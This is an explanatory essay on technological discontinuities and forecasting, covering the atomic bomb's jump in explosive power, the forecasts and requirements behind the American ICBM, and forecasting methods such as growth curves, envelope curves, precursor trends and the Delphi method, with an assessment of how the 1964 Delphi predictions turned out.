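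Bohr's doubt lasted longer because it was about the industrial effort. In 1939 he said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". He knew how hard it would be to separate the isotopes, and nobody yet had a good estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb required. The total work is the mass required multiplied by the work of separating each kilogram, and both were uncertain, so the total was extremely uncertain. Bohr would have been right if a bomb had required 44 tons of uranium-235, because separating that much would have taken nearly a thousand times as much work as separating 46 kilograms.

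When Bohr later saw the scale of the American project, he joked that he *had* been right. At its peak, the project used about 0.4% of the country's GDP and 0.2% of its workers. That was huge for a single weapon, but the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

### How big the jump was

Engineers rate explosives by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that would match one kilogram of the explosive. This figure had risen from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years before the atomic bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500, even though the calculation counts the weight of the whole bomb, not just its explosive. Grace (2015) counts fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years, followed by more than eleven at once.

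AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Fitting a straight line instead, or an exponential that leaves out the earliest gunpowder, gives over three thousand years. The jump is large under any reasonable choice of trend, and it is among the largest in AI Impacts' wider survey of technologies.

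Explosive power per dollar tells a different story. AI Impacts estimated the cost of a ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

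Thin evidence suggests that the first atomic bombs were no cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy, although the MAUD Committee had expected them to be considerably cheaper. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb, and the price of an early atomic bomb comes from a remark that a pilot made to an admiral just before take-off. There is also no long record of explosive prices from which to measure a trend.

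Energy per dollar may not be the right measure either. Grace (2015) points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that an atomic bomb needs only one aircraft, while a comparable attack with ordinary bombs needs a great many, and that aircraft and crews cost much more than the bombs they carry. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even if the cost of explosive energy did not.

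### Physics or money

The bomb fits the argument that heavy spending to reach a valuable threshold prevents a jump in value for money. In the usual version of this argument, people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so it is never a great bargain when it arrives. Grace doubts that this version applies to the bomb. Nobody had considered an atomic bomb in earlier years and rejected it as too expensive. A few years before 1945, most physicists did not think one was possible.

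In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace attributes the size of the jump mainly to physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and there is a wide gap between the strongest chemical source and the weakest nuclear one. A large gap in potential does not always produce a sudden jump, because the first version of a technology can be very inefficient. For example, the first turbojet cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster. Grace argues that the bomb could not have started out similarly weak because it needed a critical mass. If governments had spent a little on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would have had nothing for a long time and then something enormously powerful.

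The writer Gwern Branwen objected that very small nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the important question is whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build first. The Davy Crockett does not answer that question, because it came after years of experience with larger weapons. Fissile material was also so scarce in 1945 that the Americans had good reason not to use two months' production on a bomb too weak to be useful in the war.

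Money and the war explain the timing of the bomb better than they explain the size of the jump. Without the war, the same physics would probably have produced a bomb later and more cheaply. Physics may also have influenced the spending. Grace compares the bomb to toothpaste sold only in large buckets, which people would buy only because small tubes were not available. No government could buy a small amount of nuclear capability, so the choice was between a vast programme and nothing. The discovery of fission just before the largest war in history still looks like a coincidence.

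Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance abruptly, uses the bomb as a precedent. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his argument that no slightly worse nuclear weapon came first as a warning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, his opponent in the debate, expects a less impressive version of most inventions to appear earlier. Yudkowsky is right about the weapons, and a forecaster who had followed only the record of explosives would have expected something near 2 in 1945, but the physics journals did contain a warning. On 29 April 1939, a week after the Paris team published its count of neutrons, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a nuclear project immediately afterwards.

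## The intercontinental missile: several requirements met at once

Within hours of the bombing of Hiroshima, some American officers anticipated guided missiles that could carry atomic bombs. But the United States did not make such a missile a high priority until March 1954, a delay that Gainor (2011) examines in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight, coasts above the atmosphere and falls on a target about 5,000 miles away. While the physics of the atomic bomb came down to one threshold, the critical mass, an ICBM was useless as a weapon until it had a powerful enough rocket, a light enough warhead, accurate enough guidance and a nose cone that would survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere.

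### The requirements in 1951

Germany's V-2, the first effective long-range ballistic missile, carried a tonne of explosive about 200 miles. In 1946 the American air forces paid the aircraft company Convair to develop a rocket that might lead to one with a much longer range, but they soon dropped the project to save money. According to *USAF's Ballistic Missiles* (Schwiebert, 1964), the Air Force ranked long-range missiles fourth among its missile projects in June 1947, behind missiles for defence and for arming bombers and fighters.

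Funding returned with the Korean War. In January 1951 James Lipp of RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, described a ballistic missile that might be ready in 1960. It would carry 8,000 pounds for 4,000 miles, weigh 1.3 million pounds at launch, and cost three times as much as a winged rocket. That month the Air Staff asked for a missile with a range of 5,500 miles that would land within 1,500 feet of its target at least half the time. Convair got a new contract, and the project became the Atlas.

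The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. A CEP of 1,500 feet after a flight of 5,500 miles is an error of about one part in 20,000. Pat Hyland, a member of the Pentagon's Guided Missiles Committee, wrote in 1950 that no missile with a range of more than 500 miles was likely to have adequate guidance for many years. But the planned warhead, a fission bomb with a yield of about 20 kilotons (equal to 20,000 tons of TNT), would be certain to destroy a factory only if it landed close to it.

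### Yield, accuracy and the chance of a hit

Two formulas connect the size of a bomb with the accuracy it requires. The blast fills a volume, so the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield:

radius = constant × yield^(1/3)

The constant depends on how strong the target is. If misses scatter evenly in all directions around the target, then

chance of destroying the target = 1 − 0.5^((radius ÷ CEP)²)

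When the radius of destruction equals the CEP, the chance of destroying the target is, by definition, 50%. It is 94% if the radius is twice the CEP and 16% if the radius is half the CEP.

In July 1952, four months before the first full test of a thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb, the RAND analysts Hitch and Capron (1952) worked out how such bombs would affect American strategic bombing. The table gives some of the results from their paper, *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*. The target is "soft", meaning that a blast pressure of 20 pounds per square inch would completely destroy it. The three columns give their figures for good, average and poor bombing accuracy.

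| Yield | CEP 3,000 feet | CEP 5,500 feet | CEP 8,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kilotons | 23% | 7% | 4% |
| 150 kilotons | 63% | 26% | 13% |
| 1 megaton | 97% | 65% | 39% |
| 25 megatons | 100% | 100% | 99% |

These percentages fit the two formulas and imply a radius of destruction of about 1,840 feet for 20 kilotons and 6,800 feet for a megaton. The radius is 3.7 times as large for 50 times the yield.

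Accuracy still mattered for missiles, even with the hydrogen bomb. Hitch and Capron concluded that with the hydrogen bomb the CEP "becomes inconsequential", which is true of the 25-megaton bomb, but a missile could not carry anything like that yield. With the one-megaton bomb, the chance of success falls from 97% to 39% as accuracy worsens from good to poor.

### The forecasts of 1952 to 1954

The first full test, on 1 November 1952, released 10.4 megatons, but the device weighed 82 tons. The next month an Air Force committee under Clark Millikan, an aeronautics professor at Caltech, recommended planning for a 3,000-pound payload and relaxing the accuracy requirement to one mile. It treated 1962, Convair's estimate, as the earliest date for a prototype.

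In March 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller told the Air Force's scientific advisers that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could yield a megaton. Bernard Schriever, a colonel who had come to the meeting to talk about a bomber, saw that such a bomb would suit a missile. He visited von Neumann in Princeton that May to confirm this. Trevor Gardner, who had just taken charge of research and development for the Secretary of the Air Force, made the same trip twelve days later. That autumn Gardner set up a committee under von Neumann to review long-range missiles, and it became known as the Teapot Committee.

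The committee reported on 10 February 1954, two days after RAND published a study by the physicist Bruno Augenstein that reached similar technical conclusions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Augenstein had briefed the committee in December. Gardner had also filled the committee with people who already favoured ballistic missiles, as Bair (2003) points out in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*.

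| Source | Accuracy | Warhead or payload | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Staff (accuracy) and RAND (payload and date), January 1951 | 1,500 feet | 8,000 pounds | 1960 |
| Millikan's committee, December 1952 | 1 mile | 3,000 pounds | 1962 at the earliest |
| Augenstein, February 1954 | 3,000 feet | 1,500 pounds | Before 1960 |
| Teapot Committee, February 1954 | 2 to 3 nautical miles | 1,500 pounds | 1960 to 1962 |

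Augenstein's date was five years earlier than the one in the Air Force's existing plan, but it depended on more money and a higher priority for the missile.

Nobody had yet exploded a light hydrogen bomb. The first test of one with solid fuel, which needed no heavy refrigeration equipment, took place on 1 March 1954. The bomb was nearly three times as powerful as its designers had predicted. The Air Force ordered work on the Atlas to go ahead on 19 March.

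### How much accuracy the bigger bomb could replace

If the old warhead yielded 20 kilotons and the new one yielded a megaton, as von Neumann and Teller had predicted, the radius of destruction would be 3.7 times as large. The CEP could then also be 3.7 times as large without reducing the chance of destroying the target. That would relax the requirement from 1,500 feet to about 5,500 feet, or 0.9 of a nautical mile. The Teapot Committee relaxed it to two or three nautical miles, 8 to 12 times the original figure.

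The table applies the hit formula to one missile aimed at a soft target.

| Yield and CEP | Chance of destroying the target |
|---|---|
| 20 kilotons, 1,500 feet | 65% |
| 1 megaton, 3,000 feet (Augenstein) | 97% |
| 1 megaton, 1 mile (Millikan's committee) | 68% |
| 1 megaton, 2 nautical miles (Teapot Committee) | 19% |
| 1 megaton, 3 nautical miles (Teapot Committee) | 9% |

The one-mile figure from Millikan's committee is almost exactly what the higher yield would justify. Augenstein asked for more accuracy than he needed to match the original requirement. The Teapot Committee's figure is 2.2 to 3.3 times looser than a one-megaton yield would justify. Justifying it by yield alone would have taken a warhead of 11 to 36 megatons, and the 82-ton device of 1952 had produced only 10.4.

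The rest must have come from different assumptions about the target. Hitch and Capron had called the hydrogen bomb "inevitably an area weapon", because it would wreck the surrounding city wherever the attacker aimed it. They estimated that a 25-megaton bomb would collapse all housing within seven miles. By the cube-root rule, a one-megaton bomb would do the same within 2.4 miles, nearly twice the distance at which it would destroy a soft industrial target. Against housing, a one-megaton missile with a CEP of two nautical miles has a 53% chance of success, and one with a CEP of three has 28%. Most big cities are also several miles across, so a missile that misses the centre still lands on part of the city. Time's *Missiles Away* explained the change to the public by saying that a megaton warhead could destroy a large city without a precise hit.

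The planned number of missiles also suggests that the planners meant to target cities. Matching the original 65% chance against one factory would take five missiles with a CEP of two nautical miles, or eleven with a CEP of three, even if every missile worked. The 72 Soviet plants on Hitch and Capron's sample list would need between 360 and about 800 missiles. In December 1955 the Air Force planned to deploy 120, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*.

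Relaxing the accuracy requirement thus meant accepting many deaths that the technical figures leave out. Hitch and Capron estimated that attacking the 72 plants with 25-megaton bombs would kill about 15 million people. The relaxed accuracy was also sufficient only against targets that stayed soft. A one-megaton missile with a CEP of three nautical miles has about a 4% chance of destroying a structure built to withstand pressures up to 50 pounds per square inch. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) recommended sheltering American bombers for this reason.

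### Weight and heat

The lighter warhead also shrank the rocket. Schriever estimated that a missile designed in 1951 would have needed seven engines and weighed a million pounds, while the Atlas that flew had three engines and weighed about 250,000 pounds. A rocket's final speed depends mainly on how much of its launch weight is fuel, so for a given range and design, launch weight is roughly proportional to payload. Lipp's missile weighed about 160 pounds per pound of payload. At that ratio, a 1,500-pound warhead needs a missile of about 240,000 pounds. That is close to the Atlas's actual weight partly by luck, because the Atlas had a longer range than Lipp's missile and a different design. Some parts also don't shrink with the warhead. Augenstein calculated that halving the warhead's weight from 3,000 to 1,500 pounds would make the missile 40% smaller, not 50%.

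The heat of re-entry was a separate problem. Tests showed that the slender cones engineers had assumed would cut through the air best absorbed so much heat that they melted. In the summer of 1952 Julian Allen, an engineer at the government's Ames laboratory in California, proposed a blunt nose instead, which pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it so that much of the heat goes into the air. In 1957 Hugh Dryden, director of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which ran Ames, credited this idea and the light hydrogen bomb with turning the missile from "a practical impossibility to a virtual certainty". Gainor thinks historians have given Allen too little credit, though he finds much stronger evidence that the bomb influenced the decision to build the Atlas than that the blunt nose did.

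### Why linked requirements can make a jump predictable

A forecaster in 1951 might have given each of the four requirements a 50% chance of being met by 1960. If they were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be only 6%. But a light, powerful bomb would solve the warhead problem, allow a smaller rocket and make guidance easier. If those three requirements all depended on the bomb and only re-entry was independent, the chance would be 25%. A forecaster who treats linked requirements as independent will think a breakthrough much less likely than it is.

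The link also gave von Neumann and Augenstein a way to forecast. Physicists could estimate the weight and yield of future bombs, and from these an engineer could work out how large and accurate the rocket had to be. But an error in the weight would affect the whole design. In 1953 the Soviet leadership asked the physicist Andrei Sakharov how much its future hydrogen bombs would weigh. He estimated five or six tons, based on a design that later failed. Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet rocket designer, had planned for a three-ton warhead and had to enlarge his missile, the R-7. The larger missile was harder and more expensive to launch than the Atlas, which made it a worse weapon, but its size made it an excellent satellite launcher.

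The missile's speed was predictable for a different reason: as Grace points out, its range fixes how fast it must go. Ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees has an average speed over the ground of

average speed = √(g × distance ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 1,600 miles of the shortest Atlantic crossing, this comes to about 8,000 miles an hour, in line with Grace's figure of 7,000 knots. No aircraft came close. As soon as a ballistic missile could cross the Atlantic at all, it was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Early ICBMs flew at around 11,000 miles an hour, and they cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

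Grace does not claim that a jump was inevitable. There might have been none if aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, or rockets as slowly as aircraft. But because rockets improved faster, the distance a missile had to cover determined the size of the jump. Lipp's January 1951 presentation included this calculation, giving the ballistic missile a flight time of 24 minutes over 4,000 miles.

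The date of the first intercontinental missile was harder to predict than the speed it would need. Range grows with the square of speed, so a rocket needs only about 2.8 times the speed of a V-2 to go eight times as far and cross the Atlantic. But American missiles in the early 1950s showed little progress toward that speed. The Army's Redstone, which the V-2's designers began work on in 1951, had a range of 200 miles, about the same as the V-2. Tracking rocket speed could also help predict only when a missile could cross the ocean, and military planners would not pay for such a missile until it could carry a useful bomb. To predict when it could, a forecaster had to follow the weight and yield of warheads, which were secret.

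### The forecasts and the outcome

The Soviet Union made the first successful test of an ICBM, the R-7, in August 1957. The American Atlas also first flew that year, but neither missile was yet a working weapon. The first Atlas went on alert in September 1959, and the Soviet Union began to deploy the R-7 the same year.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Augenstein, February 1954: American missile in service | Before 1960 | September 1959 |
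| Teapot Committee, February 1954: American missile in service | 1960 to 1962 | September 1959 |
| CIA, 1954: Soviet missile tested and ready for series production | About 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | First successful test in 1957, deployment from 1959 |
| RAND, 1956: Soviet missile capability | 1960 to 1961 | As above |
| CIA, March 1957: Soviet missile ready for use | 1960 or 1961 | As above |

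Augenstein's date was right, and the committee's was slightly late. Both depended on an urgent programme, which the reports helped to bring about. Gardner's plan called for $1.5 billion over five years, whereas the Atlas had received $26 million in the previous four budgets combined. The earlier estimate of 1962 may have been reasonable given so little money. The first operational Atlas used radio signals from the ground to correct its course, and its accuracy was well within the relaxed requirement.

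American forecasts of the Soviet missile were worse. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1954) admitted to having no firm evidence about which missiles the Soviet Union was developing. The analysts reasoned from German work, American experience and Soviet industry, and assumed that a concerted effort had begun in the late 1940s. The Soviet government did not approve the R-7 until May 1954, within weeks of the decision on the Atlas. The analysts therefore expected development to take about three times as long as it did. If they had known the real starting date and added the Teapot Committee's six to eight years, they would have predicted 1960 to 1962, which was still late but closer than their forecast of 1963.

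When the CIA wrote its estimate in March 1957, five months before the R-7's successful test, it still had no direct evidence that the missile existed. Most of its information had come from German engineers whom the Soviet Union had taken east after the war and had kept out of its own programme since the late 1940s. The estimate did correctly predict that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957. RAND's analysts had warned the year before that American intelligence had tended to underestimate Soviet progress in nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the estimates became too high and stayed too high until aerial and satellite photographs showed how few missiles there were.

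The lack of evidence also affected American policy. The Teapot Committee could not tell how far the Soviet programme had got, so it wrote that it could not rule out a Soviet lead. That possibility was its main argument for building the Atlas quickly.

### Technical limits or a preference for bombers

Historians disagree about whether the United States could have started sooner. Edmund Beard argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that the country could have had the missile considerably earlier, and that Air Force officers delayed it because they were attached to piloted aircraft. Gainor replies that the main obstacles were technical, and that a missile made little sense before the hydrogen bomb.

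Bair's budget figures support Beard. Between 1951 and 1954 the Air Force spent $226 million on the Snark and $248 million on the Navaho, both winged missiles, but only $26 million on the Atlas. In 1952 and 1953 the Air Staff also turned down requests from the Air Force's own research command to speed up the Atlas, which Gainor accepts was bureaucratic foot-dragging.

But many scientists had been as doubtful as the pilots. Schwiebert, an Air Force historian who may have wanted to defend the service, writes that General John Sessums urged a scientific panel in 1950 to support a stronger ballistic missile programme. The panel ridiculed him, asking whether he was trying to sell a meteorite, since no known material could survive re-entry. Civilian leaders also had other priorities. President Truman's director of missiles, the car executive K. T. Keller, followed his instructions to give priority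 to missiles for shooting down bombers.

The accuracy the Air Staff required in 1951, a CEP of 1,500 feet, would have made the missile about as effective as a bomber against a soft target. The requirement was twice as strict as what Hitch and Capron counted as good accuracy for a bomber, which can make it look like an excuse for delay, but the missile needed the extra accuracy because its bomb was smaller. With that CEP, a 20-kiloton missile has a 65% chance against a soft target, compared with their figure of 63% for a bomber dropping 150 kilotons with good accuracy.

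The Soviet programme is a useful comparison because the army ran it and had no bombers to protect. Yet the Soviet government also gave long-range missiles little attention until it had tested a thermonuclear bomb, in August 1953. This supports Gainor on the importance of explosive power. The Soviet case supports him less on weight, because a heavy warhead made an ICBM expensive but not impossible. The Soviets went ahead with a warhead of five or six tons and successfully tested their missile three years later.

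The dispute then depends on whether the Air Force should have bet on the hydrogen bomb before anyone had tested it. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find the design that worked until 1951, so it is hard to accept Beard's view that success was almost assured once Truman approved the bomb's development in January 1950. Without a hydrogen bomb, a large missile carrying a 20-kiloton warhead would have had a 2% chance of destroying a soft target, even with a CEP of two nautical miles. By the end of 1952, however, the bomb had been tested successfully, Allen had solved the heating problem, and a committee had told the Air Force to relax its requirements. The Air Force took another 15 months to give the missile a high priority, and the preference for bombers explains that delay better than the technical limits do.

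## Technological forecasting after 1945

Forecasters of the bomb and the missile had relied on physical theory, but planners for a whole air force had to consider hundreds of technologies, most of which had no comparable theory. In November 1944 Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán what science might offer over the coming decades. Von Kármán's committee delivered *Toward New Horizons* in December 1945. The National Research Council considers the report arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting.

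The Air Force repeated the exercise about once a decade, relying less each time on independent scientists. These studies were based on panels' opinions, and outsiders could not check how the panels had reached them. Ralph Lenz, an Air Force planner, looked for methods that a forecaster could write down. His MIT master's thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959), was an early attempt. Textbooks followed, including Marvin Cetron's *Technological Forecasting* (1969) and Joseph Martino's *Technological Forecasting for Decisionmaking* (1972).

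By 1971 the field had its own jargon. In *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971), the National Materials Advisory Board complained that terms like "relevance trees" and "morphological analysis" confused the managers who had to decide whether to pay for a forecast. The board also found that reliable time-series data were often missing, even for mature technologies.

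Many of the new tools tried to improve on simple extrapolation, which works only while the forces behind a trend persist.

### Growth curves

A growth curve lets a trend slow down as it nears a limit. The most common one is the logistic curve:

level = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the level reaches half the ceiling. The forecaster fits the curve to past measurements and reads off a predicted date for any level below the ceiling.

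Early measurements provide very little information about the ceiling. The growth rate is k × (1 − level ÷ ceiling), so a technology that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its original rate. The table shows three curves that start at 1 with k equal to 0.3 a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
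| 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 27 | 35 | 37 |
| 16 | 55 | 108 | 122 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 | 403 |

In year 8 a forecaster whose measurements are accurate to within 10% cannot tell these curves apart. If the capability threshold is 150, the technology will cross it about nine years later on two of the curves and never on the third. By year 12 the lowest curve has separated from the other two, which still differ by only about 4%.

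Physical law sometimes sets an upper limit on performance, as it does for the efficiency of a heat engine. Otherwise, the forecaster has to guess the limit. Magee found signs of a limit in only three of 45 performance measures, which suggests that many such guesses will be too low.

The ceiling is no longer a problem when the quantity is a market share, because a share cannot exceed 100%. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric, who both served on the materials board's committee, published a model of how a new technology replaces an old one. If f is the new technology's share, then

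f ÷ (1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

The logarithm of the left-hand side rises in a straight line over time, so in principle two measurements are enough for a forecast. If a new material's market share grows from 2% to 5% in four years, it will reach 50% about 16 years after the first measurement and 90% after about 26. But if the second share was really 4%, the material will take about 22 years to reach 50%, so an error of one percentage point changes the forecast by more than five years.

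The Fisher–Pry model also assumes that once a replacement begins, it will run to completion, but compact fluorescent lamps were still replacing incandescent bulbs when LEDs replaced both. The model cannot be used to predict when a technology will first become good enough to use, because it covers only the adoption of technologies that already work.

### Envelope curves

Even a correct ceiling applies to only one technology, and a different technology may exceed it. Particle accelerators became a favourite example. In a cyclotron, an alternating voltage pushes particles each time they come round. As the particles approach the speed of light, relativity makes them fall out of step with the voltage, and the method begins to fail. A forecaster who fitted a growth curve to cyclotrons in 1940 could have found roughly the right ceiling, but physicists passed it within the decade by building a machine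 that adjusted the voltage's frequency.

An envelope curve is a smooth line drawn over the tops of successive growth curves. The forecaster plots the best performance of any machine at each date, then extends the curve to estimate when a capability will arrive, without having to know what kind of machine will provide it. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's accelerator gave protons an energy of about 0.7 million electronvolts. In 1960 a machine at Brookhaven in New York reached 33 billion. The highest energy had risen tenfold every six years on average, across several designs that each levelled off.

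The envelope continues to rise only if someone invents the next design. If beam energies had kept growing at the same pace, they would have reached 3.3 million trillion electronvolts by 2008. The Large Hadron Collider, which opened that year, was designed for beams of 7 trillion, about 470,000 times less. Part of the gap arose because physicists' aims changed. Two beams that meet head-on can produce the same collision energy as a much more energetic beam hitting a stationary target. By that measure, the collider's design was equivalent to about 100,000 trillion electronvolts, still some 30 times below the envelope.

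An envelope can also be too low, as one drawn through the record of explosives would have been in 1945.

### Precursor trends

Lenz's best-known example avoids some of these problems by using one technology to forecast another. A precursor trend is an earlier series that a later one follows after a lag. Lenz used the speed of combat aircraft to forecast the speed of airliners:

airliner speed in year t = combat aircraft speed in year (t − lag)

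Forecasters can predict airliner speeds from the speeds of existing combat aircraft, without extrapolating, if they look no further ahead than the lag between the two. The speeds were linked because air forces paid to develop faster engines and airframes, and airlines could later buy aircraft that used what the manufacturers had learned. For about fifty years, the speeds of military and civil aircraft both doubled roughly every decade. At that rate, a ten-year lag means airliners are half as fast as the combat aircraft of the day.

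The method can be tried on jet aircraft. The Messerschmitt Me 262 entered service in 1944 with a top speed of about 540 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 brought similar speeds to American airlines 14 years later, in 1958. The F-100, the first American fighter to fly faster than sound in level flight, entered service in 1954, so the same lag would put the first supersonic airliner in 1968.

The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, and the Anglo-French Concorde flew two months later. The forecast's apparent accuracy depends on which aircraft the forecaster pairs to calculate the lag. The first jet airliner, the slower de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, only eight years after the Me 262, and an eight-year lag would put the first supersonic airliner in 1962.

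A much bigger failure followed. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Airlines instead bought the Boeing 747, which was hardly faster than the 707 but carried more than twice as many people. Airliners still fly just below the speed of sound, where they are especially efficient. Supersonic aircraft burned far more fuel per passenger, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

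Military aircraft speeds had shown what engineers could build, but not what airlines would pay for. Speed matters more to a fighter, which may be shot down if it is slow, than to an airliner, which would only arrive later. The military trend also stopped. The F-35, a fighter of the 2010s, has a lower top speed than the F-104 of 1958. A forecaster who uses a precursor therefore needs to know why the second series has followed the first, and to check whether that reason still holds at the threshold being forecast.

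### The first laboratory proof

Forecasters cannot fit a curve to the performance of a technology that does not yet exist. In *Designing the Future* (1967), Robert Prehoda suggested starting instead from the first laboratory proof that something is possible. He called this the "Hahn–Strassmann point", after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's discovery of nuclear fission. Forecasters would watch for such proofs and then estimate how long engineers would need to turn them into something useful.

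The title of Doyle's paper, *How to Plot a Breakthrough*, suggests a similar hope that forecasters could graph such events. Once a laboratory device exists, they can at least measure its performance and compare it with the capability threshold.

The lag between a laboratory proof and a working technology is difficult to forecast, because the proof removes one reason for doubt while the engineering may remain almost entirely unsolved. The first atomic test came six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's fission experiment. Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine in 1937, and jet fighters entered service seven years later. But physicists in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory fused hydrogen nuclei in 1934, and fusion had still not produced useful power by the end of the century.

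Proof that a technology is possible can be hard to recognise. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had probably split uranium in 1934, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. Hahn and Strassmann's later work did not prove that a bomb was possible either, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons fission releases.

Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a guide written for NATO, distinguishes between new scientific knowledge, a laboratory demonstration, a full-scale prototype, first operational use and wide adoption. A forecast should make clear which of these stages its date refers to. The first successful Soviet missile test, for instance, belongs to the prototype stage.

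### The Delphi method

When forecasters had neither a trend nor a theory, they still had to ask experts. Dayé (2018) traces the Delphi method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts could predict. In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after several rounds of questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

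In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously and without meeting. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. RAND wanted to keep the benefits of a discussion without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result.

The most famous example is the study of the next fifty years in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects including science, automation, space and weapons, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

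The science panel first listed breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each member divided the probability of each breakthrough among several periods, and the organisers calculated the year by which that member gave it a 50% chance. They reported the median and quartiles of these years. In the third round, they asked members who disagreed with the majority to explain why, and in the fourth they shared those reasons with the whole panel.

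The median forecast for correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes moved from 1993 to 2000, and the quartiles narrowed from 1982 and 2033 to 1990 and 2010. Over all the repeated questions, the final gap between the quartiles was typically five-eighths of the original.

Agreement among panellists does not make a forecast accurate. The panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The organisers had reworded the question between rounds, and they could not tell how much of the change came from the new wording and how much from the exchange of views. It is also hard to say whether 1983 was right, because that depends on what "personality" means. The tranquilliser Valium, which may or may not count, went on sale in 1963, while the panel was still answering.

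The study also found that the gap between the quartiles of the panel's estimates was on average about as long as the expected time to the event. For something the panel expected in 2000, 36 years away, the quartiles typically fell in 1988 and 2024. The date by which the experts felt 90% sure an event would happen was about 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date, so if they gave an event an even chance of happening within ten years, they were typically 90% sure it would happen within 18.

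The weapons panel also gave separate dates for normal development and for a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. When it then had to give a single date, which meant guessing whether a crash programme would happen, its precision fell by 30%. The date of the Atlas had been uncertain for the same reason.

### How the 1964 dates turned out

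| Forecast | Median date (quartiles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967 and 1970) | Achieved in 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980 and 2000) | No reactor had produced net energy by 2000 |
| A machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984 and 2000) | Machines that could read such tests, diagrams included, came in the 2020s |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 (1987 and 2000) | Not achieved by 2000 |
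| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983 and 2000) | Not achieved by 2000 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 (1990 and 2010) | French doctors reported a success in 2000 |

The satellite forecast was the easiest of these, because the work was already under way. Gordon and Helmer attributed the space panel's close agreement about the next 15 years to its firm timetable. But that timetable depended on budgets, and the United States later cut spending on space. The panels had expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, none of which happened.

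The IQ question was originally about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. The organisers replaced this with a test that a machine could pass or fail, and the panel then converged on 1990. The more precise wording made it easy to check the forecast, which was wrong by more than thirty years.

Simply assuming steady growth would have predicted world population better than the panel did. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year from 1963 would have given 6.4 billion. The panel also expected about 8 billion people in 2100, a figure the world reached in 2022. Its members had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the spread of contraception, but they expected it much too soon.

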